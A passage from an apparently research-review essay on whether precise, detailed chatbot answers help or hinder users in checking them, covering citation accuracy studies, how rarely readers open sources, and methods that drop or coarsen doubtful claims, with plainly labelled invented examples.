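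These figures are invented. Verschuere and colleagues also studied lies, whereas a false detail from a chatbot is usually closer to an honest mistake. Detail may be a weaker sign of truth among people who are trying to be accurate, as the 1981 study of eyewitnesses suggests, though more precise estimates do tend to have smaller errors. Users can also sometimes detect a model's invented details because its answers are inconsistent. ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils when asked several times, and a user who had asked twice would have had good reason to doubt all of them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants found a mistake this way, after ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006.

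There is some evidence for one of the argument's two parts, that the precision of a model's answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. Besides the birthday evidence, Ellinger and colleagues found that the gap in specificity between a model's answer and the reference answer only weakly predicted whether the model's answer was wrong.

The other part, that readers still treat a model's precision as they would a person's, seems to be untested. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, Kim and colleagues added or removed whole explanations, and Palod and colleagues compared kinds of explanation. To test it, researchers would need to show people the same claim with "1871" and with "14 March 1871", in true and false versions, and tell some of them that a person wrote it and others that a model did. If readers trusted the exact date equally whichever they were told, they would be applying to models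 a rule that works for people. They might instead have learned to discount a model's precision, since most of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed already knew that chatbots make things up.

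## Does detail make an answer easier or harder to check?

Detail makes a single claim easier to check, but a detailed answer often contains more claims than a reader has time to check. If a chatbot writes that Ilse Marwede, a botanist invented for this example, published her guide to mosses in 1904, a library catalogue that lists it under 1907 refutes the claim. Hardly anything a reader could find would disprove the vaguer claim that she made an important contribution to botany. Coarse claims such as "born in Germany" can also be easy to check, but more of the possible evidence would contradict a precise claim, and a title or a date gives the reader something to search for.

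Suppose a reader has ten minutes to check claims picked at random, spends one minute on each and recognises every false one they check. In both of these invented answers, a tenth of the claims are false.

| Claims in the answer | False claims | Claims checked | False claims found, on average | False claims left unfound, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

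The reader finds one false claim on average in either answer, but the longer answer still has five more. There is also a 32% chance that the reader finds none of its six. In general, if the error rate is e, the answer has N claims and the reader can check b of them, then

false claims left unfound = e × (N − b)

so every claim beyond the reader's budget adds e to the total. Random checks are still a useful test of the whole answer, since a reader who finds one error in ten claims can infer that there are more. A reader who cares about only a few of the claims can also check those first.

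Checking a claim often takes more than a minute. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), checking one claim in an expert-level research report can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

### Citation precision and citation recall

A citation saves the reader from searching for evidence, provided that the cited page supports the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer does this:

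citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences about the outside world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A page that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the cited pages together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. Here is how the measures work on four sentences about Marwede:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
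|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Leipzig in 1871 | One gives the place, another the year | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| She studied the mosses of the Harz | One confirms it, another is about a different botanist | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| She published a guide to them in 1904 | One mentions the guide but not the date | No | 0 of 1 |
| The guide won a medal | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 50% (two out of four), and citation precision is 60% (three out of five). Like factual precision, both measure whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

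Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Human annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, then checked its citations.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

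On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Engines with higher citation precision seemed less useful to annotators (a correlation of −0.96). This is weak evidence of a general rule, because the correlation is based on only four averages, which differ by less than 0.3 points on the usefulness scale. But annotators found YouChat's answers very useful even though citations supported only one sentence in nine.

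Liu and colleagues suggest that engines with high precision often copied from their sources, including passages that didn't answer the question. For example, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society.

One of their examples repeats Bard's false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but cites a NASA page for it. That page is about the first such planet that researchers confirmed with the telescope, not about a picture. The citation makes the mistake easy to find only for readers who open the page.

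### Citations in recent research reports

Since then, companies have released "deep research" systems, which search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked and whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of cited claims. A reader who glances at a linked page will therefore usually notice nothing wrong.

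Not all the failed claims are false, because the language model that judged support also failed claims that the page didn't mention or left uncertain. The researchers' program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model that wrote the answer may have taken from elsewhere.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

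| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, since the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The experiment varied the amount of searching, not the amount of detail, so longer reports, more specific claims or more sources to keep apart could each explain the decline.

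An answer that makes more claims doesn't always have a larger share of unsupported ones. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5's ordinary web search with its deep research mode.

| GPT-5 | Statements per answer | Relevant statements without support in any listed source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 34.9 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
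| Deep research | 141.6 | 12.5% | 79.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives about eight unsupported relevant statements per web-search answer and 15 per research report, so the number nearly doubled even though the unsupported share fell by almost four fifths. At one minute each, checking every statement in a report would take well over two hours. Perplexity's deep research mode did far worse, with 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported in much shorter answers. These figures are approximate because the language model that judged support agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

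Results from different citation tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Part of the variation comes from the checkers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five automatic checkers judged the same answers, and the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Most of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting citations that did support the text.

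Many citation errors arise when a system combines sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1–15% of the sampled sentences. In one system, AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%.

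The agent that writes AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on notes that had none. A reader can't easily tell the unsupported statements from the citation mistakes, because in both cases the cited page doesn't confirm the claim.

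Exact figures can be hard to trace even when the source is available. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines research papers written by AI agents, whose experiments produce thousands of recorded results. The same value often appears in several records for different quantities, so a checker who finds the number still has to establish which record the claim refers to.

### Citations that nobody opens

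People seem to like citations whether or not they support the text. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people ask their own questions, see answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for the better one. From about 12,000 votes, the researchers estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334).

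For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited page with the claim attached to it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers found that the irrelevant citations included loosely related sources and claims that departed subtly from the page, so many of them were probably not absurd choices.

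The analysis is correlational, and longer answers have room for more citations, so it doesn't prove that adding an irrelevant link wins votes. But training a model on these votes would do little to make it favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

One likely reason is that few people open the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google pages with an AI-written summary. Many of them may have wanted only a quick answer, and the researchers counted clicks on no more than three sources per summary. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and click rates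 were still below 25% for every system.

Some people do check consistently. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which 82 participants consulted outside sources for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Sources can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Bad citations also seem to stop raising trust once people open them. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), some answers had random citations. When participants checked those citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Distrustful people may be more likely to check, so the checking didn't necessarily cause the lower trust. However, in a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on an answer when it had references, but the researchers found no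 evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

### What experts miss in their own fields

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, tested readers who should have been unusually good at spotting false references. Ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. An AI system answered using text from the papers. The experts first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of error types.

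| Type of error | Experts who noticed it unaided | Experts who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in details | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented parts of references | 1 | 8 |

The checklist column appears to count only errors that an expert hadn't already noticed. For references, the researchers' summary table gives eight experts, but their text names only five. Either way, the checklist changed what experts found. It made the most difference for invented parts of references, such as author names, dates, journals and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). Only one expert had noticed such an error without the checklist, because the system got that expert's own name wrong.

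These references are some of the easiest details to check. In an earlier phase of the study, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. The experts apparently focused on the science and skipped the references. They always used the checklist on their second reading, so rereading may explain some of what they newly found. The system also used Mixtral, a small older model that probably makes up more than current models do. The researchers counted the experts who noticed errors rather than the errors themselves, so the results don't show what share of the false references anyone caught.

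Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on individual claims by asking PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among these, the researchers hid claims with known answers, four fifths of which they had altered to make them wrong. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Since there were four altered claims for every unaltered one, the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the altered claims.

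The specialists then reviewed the same kind of claims with help. When an AI checker disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Repeated attempts may have contributed, but the specialists also had a much easier job because they could compare two sets of evidence for a claim and no longer had to find it all themselves.

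### Tying each claim to a passage

A quoted passage can give ordinary readers some of the same help. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants suggested that chatbots show relevant excerpts from their sources, because reading these would take less effort than opening and searching the pages. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), annotators took roughly half as long to check text when its citations pointed to short passages rather than whole documents.

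The passage can also be too short. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that four models' citations supported the text less well when the models had to cite individual sentences instead of larger pieces. In one example, splitting the source into sentences separated the name Alberic III from the relationship that the question was about, so the cited text no longer proved the answer, although the answer was correct. A useful passage therefore needs to be short enough to read quickly but long enough to make sense alone.

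Detail helps with checking when each precise claim comes with such a passage and there are few enough claims to check. An answer only looks checkable when a link leads to a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the fact, or when a reference is so complete that nobody thinks to look it up. Even with passages, an answer can contain too many claims to check. If passages cut the time per claim in the earlier example to 30 seconds, the reader could check 20 of the 60 claims in ten minutes and would still miss four of the six false ones on average.

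## Can a model give only the detail it can support?

A model that is unsure of a detail can leave it out, hedge it or state it less precisely. Suppose a model writes in a draft that Ilse Marwede, the invented botanist, published her guide to mosses in 1904, when the right year is 1907. It could drop the date, write "probably in 1904", or write "in the first decade of the twentieth century". Only the last version gives the reader true information about when the guide appeared.

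Readers can't tell exactly what hedges mean. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that "likely" has no fixed meaning, and that even "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are right. Ellinger and Groh add that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves it unclear whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that hedges can still help readers judge an answer if the hedges match the model's internal confidence. A model can also make a claim less specific and then hedge it.

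### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes claims from an answer until it has a chosen probability of containing no errors. GPT-4 first answers a question and splits its answer into claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. A program deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new answer.

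The threshold comes from questions for which people have already checked GPT-4's claims. For each one, the researchers find the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim survives at that threshold or any higher one. They sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and use the one in position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of answers that may contain an error. With nine checked questions and α = 20%, this is the eighth threshold. If a tenth question comes from the same source, its own safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth, in which case the filtered answer has no false claims.

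On biographies, this raised the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half the claims. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy no longer gave his date and place of birth or his three nominations for a literary award, but it still mentioned his newspaper, his books and his teaching. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. The researchers tested only 50 questions of each kind.

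The 80% is an average over questions, so it doesn't apply to each answer separately. It also includes empty answers, which count as correct because they contain no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much counting empty answers can matter. It applies the same kind of filter to two models that answer three sets of questions from retrieved documents.

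| Target | Answers fully supported | Claims kept | Answers with any content left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.6–76.0% | All | – |
| 90% | 88.7–91.3% | 19.7–60.3% | 32.0–78.0% |
| 95% | 95.8–97.2% | 4.4–31.1% | 9.7–51.4% |

In the worst case, the filter left fewer than one answer in ten with any content. If empty answers count as fully supported here too, the 3–4% of answers with an unsupported claim must all be among those with content. Between 29% and 43% of the non-empty answers would then contain an unsupported claim, even though the filter met its 95% target.

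The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the checked ones. According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), this condition can fail if, for example, users phrase their questions differently or the developer switches to a new model.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to leave out doubtful facts as it writes, so that a user can ask for a particular level of accuracy, a method they call Factuality-Controlled Generation. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write biographies of 500 people, and used GPT-4 to split these into individual facts. They asked Mistral whether each fact was true and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. For each accuracy target from 10% to 100%, they deleted the facts with the lowest confidence one by one until the share of correct facts reached the target. They then trained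 Mistral on the shortened biographies, each paired with its target.

The table gives the share of biographies of 183 other people that met the requested level.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

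Training raised the share of fully accurate biographies from 0% to only 23.6%. Oddly, the trained model was more likely to reach 80% accuracy when asked for 100% than when asked for 80%, since a fully accurate biography also meets the lower targets. On average, it wrote more accurately when asked for more accuracy, but it hadn't learned how much to leave out for each target.

### Making claims coarser instead

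Deleting a detail that the model can only partly support also removes the part it can support. If a model can support the year of Marwede's birth but not the day, deleting the whole date loses the year too.

DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), the method from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, samples several answers and keeps the part they agree on. For the three birthdays ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils, it would return "1958". If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "I don't know". Taking more samples, or sampling more randomly, makes the answer less detailed.

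Using DRAG and simply letting PaLM 2-M say "I don't know" both reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. But the model abstained on only 7% of questions with DRAG, compared with up to 20% when it was allowed to say "I don't know". In place of those extra abstentions, DRAG mostly produced correct but less detailed answers.

A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Selective Abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues propose, therefore treats each claim separately:

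1. The model writes an answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score.
3. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser and coarser versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too.
4. A program selects the most specific version that scores above the threshold.
5. The model rebuilds the answer from the selected versions.

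For the date of Marwede's guide, the model might produce these versions and scores (all invented):

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The guide appeared in 1904 | 55% |
| The guide appeared between 1900 and 1910 | 88% |
| The guide appeared in the early twentieth century | 97% |
| No claim about the date | – |

A threshold of 85% selects the decade, and one of 95% selects the early twentieth century. A method that only removes claims would delete the date at either threshold.

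Goren and colleagues evaluate the rebuilt answers by risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims that a program can't find support for in Wikipedia, or one minus factual precision. Coverage is the information in the new answer divided by the information in the original. They measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down the possibilities. Changing "born in London" to "born in England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

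Each threshold gives one pair of risk and coverage values, and these pairs form a curve. A smaller area under the curve means less risk for the same amount of information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with removal.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% |
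| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.22% | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.47% | 9.93% |
| Average | 20.68% | 13.24% |

Coarsening beat removal for every model. Goren and colleagues emphasise the 35.61% reduction in area for GPT-5.2, but that model made few errors to begin with, so its area fell only from 11.64 to 7.49, out of a maximum of 100. The area for gpt-oss-120b fell by a smaller percentage, about 26%, but by more points, from 60.43 to 44.56.

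A simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of versions, came much closer to Selective Abstraction. Selective Abstraction's area was 7–8% smaller on average, and no smaller for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. So most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting doubtful claims one at a time, not from the ordered series. The researchers also adapted DRAG to long answers. When both methods kept the same amount of information, DRAG's risk was higher than Selective Abstraction's by an average of 16 percentage points on biographies and 26 on LongFact.

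The method can only be as good as the model's confidence scores. If a model is 98% confident in a false date, the date stays in the answer. The extra steps also take about as much time as having the model reason for longer.

### Sets of possible answers

In Selective Abstraction, the model itself determines what the coarser version of a claim says, whereas Jiang and colleagues derive it from the model's sampled answers. They treat a claim as the set of possibilities it leaves open, so "in 1904" leaves one year open and "between 1904 and 1907" leaves four. A coarser claim has a larger set that contains the smaller one.

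Suppose that a model answers the question about Marwede's guide 100 times. It gives 1904 in 45 answers, 1907 in 25, 1905 in 15 and 1931 in 15. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of how close they are to it in meaning:

| Answers in the set | Share of samples | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 45% | It appeared in 1904 |
| 1904, 1905 | 60% | It appeared in 1904 or 1905 |
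| 1904, 1905, 1907 | 85% | It appeared between 1904 and 1907 |
| All four | 100% | It appeared in the early twentieth century |

The year 1905 is added before 1907, although the model gave 1905 less often, because adding answers by frequency would sometimes produce sets that no natural phrase describes. A language model then writes a claim that covers every answer in the set and as little else as possible.

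The researchers must still choose what share of the samples the claim has to cover. They try different shares on half the questions, for which they have correct answers, and use a statistical test to find the shares that keep the error rate below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20% and a confidence level of 90%, the procedure has at least a 90% chance of picking a share that gives an error rate of at most 20% on further questions of the same kind.

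This guarantee covers the error rate over many questions, as measured by the program that grades the answers. It doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is right or ensure that the answer is useful, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of questions.

For SimpleQA and Natural Questions, two sets of short questions, accuracy on the other half stayed within the guaranteed range. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small Llama 3 model became more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which had scored 38.2%. That comparison favours Llama, because they changed the grading to accept its less specific answers, while GPT-4o's score comes from the standard test.

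Asking the model directly to be less specific worked badly. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence the researchers asked for.

### Training a model to choose the level

All of these methods except Factuality-Controlled Generation rework answers that the model has already written. Without such methods, more capable models may be especially unlikely to give vague answers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to a correct general statement and a wrong specific one. Smaller models gave the general statement a higher probability, while larger models favoured the specific one, perhaps because the online text they learn from is usually specific.

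Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to choose a suitable level of detail in a single answer. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died, and looked for the most detailed answer that at least 16 of the 20 samples supported. Suppose 14 samples give Marwede's birthday as 14 March 1871, five give other days scattered across 1871, and one gives a day in 1872. No day or month reaches 16, but the year 1871 has 19, so they train the model to answer "1871". If no level of detail reaches 16, they train it to answer "I don't know".

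The targets therefore depend on the model. Gemma 4 31B, the largest, had 1,318 targets with an exact day, while LFM2.5 1.2B, the smallest, had 89. The training also included a few questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these, the target was the most specific correct answer that the model rated as more probable than 20 wrong ones.

To score the results, Ellinger and Groh use a measure they call utility. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0. A correct answer scores according to how much it narrows down the possibilities:

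| Date | Score | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | City | 1 |
| Month | 0.73 | Region | 0.80 |
| Year | 0.54 | Country | 0.51 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Century | 0.18 | | |

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about the year of Marwede's birth. Giving only the year has an expected score of

0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.46

If the day has a probability q of being right, giving the full date has an expected score of

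q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1 = 2q − 1

This is above 0.46 only if q is more than about 73%. A model that is 70% sure of the day should therefore give just the year, even though the day is probably right.

In the sampling example, 14 of 20 samples (70%) agreed on the day, so the year is the better answer under both the training rule and the utility. If 15 had agreed (75%), the day would have slightly higher utility, but the rule would still select the year. The researchers fixed the cut-off at 16 for all models rather than deriving it from the utility.

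They compared the trained models with DRAG and with a simple rule that reduces every answer to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. They chose that level after seeing the test results, which makes the rule harder to beat. The table shows average utility multiplied by 100.

| Model and question | Original | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
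| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both dates and places. It beat the best fixed level in all six of those comparisons, though only three of the differences are clearly larger than chance. DRAG did better on places for Ministral and Qwen, but it needs 20 samples per answer, while the trained models need one.

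Gemma gained on dates but would have done better by always giving the year. The cut-off of 16 agreeing samples out of 20 may have been too low. When Ellinger and Groh required all 20 to agree, the utility of Gemma's targets for dates rose from 26.4 to 35.7 on their development questions, but they didn't retrain the model to see whether the stricter cut-off would help.

The models also learned something more general than dates and places. On three other sets of questions, all four were more likely to give a less specific answer when the original model had been less confident.

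### What an error costs

The score of −1 for an error is a choice, and it strongly affects which answer is best. The next table repeats the calculation for Marwede's birthday with other penalties, still assuming that the year is 95% likely to be right.

| Points lost for an error | How likely the day must be for the full date to score better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 9 | 91% |

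When Ellinger and Groh rescored their results without penalizing errors, much of the improvement disappeared. On places, all four trained models scored lower than the originals. Ministral's score fell from 43.9 before training to 11.1 after, because it gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. On dates, Qwen scored slightly lower, while the other three still scored higher. So whether the training improved most of these answers depends on how much worse an error is than a blank.

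Users differ in how much they value accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' preferences from their choices between pairs of responses. A language model had scored each response's accuracy out of 10. An average user chose a response that scored 10 over an otherwise identical one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. In the estimates, 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, while a quarter gave it at least 1.6 times the average weight.

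Some of that variation may come from mistakes by the model that scored the responses. Users may also have cared about errors but failed to notice them. A low weight on accuracy is therefore weak evidence that someone would knowingly accept false details. A fixed penalty also treats every error alike, however much harm it could do.

### Agreement without truth

Sampling exposes details that a model makes up afresh each time, as with Bils's birthday, but not a mistake that the model repeats. When Ellinger and Groh asked Gemma about the chemist Harold Urey, all 20 samples gave his birth year as 1898, but he was born in 1893. The trained model dropped the day and month, as intended, but still answered "1898". All 20 samples about Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, also gave his place of death as Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa.

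Mohri and Hashimoto, like Jiang and colleagues, check against known answers, which offers some protection. If a model often repeats the same mistakes, the mistakes will show up in the checked questions and the threshold will rise. But the check doesn't show which repeated claim is false. Urey's birth year would still get the highest possible count, so a filter based on counts would have to remove many true claims before it removed that one.

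### Correct answers that say too little

An answer can also become too coarse to be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to suit different levels of confidence. At a middle level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say only that he was born in 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to refute but tells the reader almost nothing.

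Ellinger and Groh tested for this problem by comparing each model's answers with generic ones such as "an author", on questions like who wrote a particular book. Under their rules, a correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats a wrong answer, and the more specific of two correct answers wins. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Training a model to win such comparisons could therefore teach it to say "an author" whenever it is in doubt. The utility for dates and places guards against this by giving very broad answers a low score.

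In a longer example from Goren and colleagues, Qwen3-30B explained the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 campaign for the ALS Association in which people filmed themselves being drenched with ice water. At a threshold of 95%, the share of unsupported claims fell from 55% to 26%, and the answer kept about half its information. But the answer now included the claims that the challenge was "a marketing campaign in marketing history" and that Oprah Winfrey "participated in an event".

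The same rewriting also made one claim misleading. The original answer said the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. The cautious version dropped the first figure and kept the second, so a reader would think the campaign had raised only $2.8 million. Treating claims separately can't prevent this, because "a further $2.8 million" depends on the claim before it. Goren and colleagues found that their method usually preserves such connections.

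### Do people accept coarser answers?

The most direct evidence is a small test in which Goren and colleagues compared 100 original answers with versions from Selective Abstraction. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could look up facts on the web, saw the answers without labels and chose the one more useful to the person who had asked.

| Model that wrote the answers | Abstracted version preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
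|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| The four open models | 55 | 16 | 9 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

The judges preferred the abstracted versions for the weaker models, whose answers contained more errors to remove. For GPT-5.2, they usually preferred the original. Often the two versions were about equally accurate, and the original was more specific or better organised. GPT-5.2 is also the model for which Selective Abstraction improved most over removal in the biographies, so a better curve doesn't necessarily mean a more useful answer. As models make fewer errors, coarsening removes fewer of them and can make answers less useful overall, unless the method is better at finding the few claims that need it.

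Only one person judged any of the pairs, agreeing with the majority of the GPT-5.6 runs on 25 of 30. That isn't enough to show what users in general would accept. The judges could also check the facts, which most readers don't do, so they may have given more credit for accuracy than readers would.

Other evidence suggests that people prefer the more detailed of two answers when both seem sound. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives an example in which human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details to one with broad, superficial information. Most of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred a narrow range that they knew was wrong to a very wide one that was right. But that wide range was nearly useless, whereas many readers would be satisfied with a birth year, such as "1871", instead of an exact date.

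People and tasks differ, so a setting that users can adjust may work better than one level of caution for everyone. Selective Abstraction has such a setting, a confidence threshold, and Goren and colleagues describe how to use checked questions to choose the threshold for a target error rate. In their tests, the actual rate was usually close to the target. A user can't get the same control just by asking the model for it. Goren and colleagues found that putting the threshold in the prompt produced no meaningful trade-off between risk and coverage, and Gong and colleagues found that asking an untrained model for 90% accuracy didn't make its biographies more accurate.
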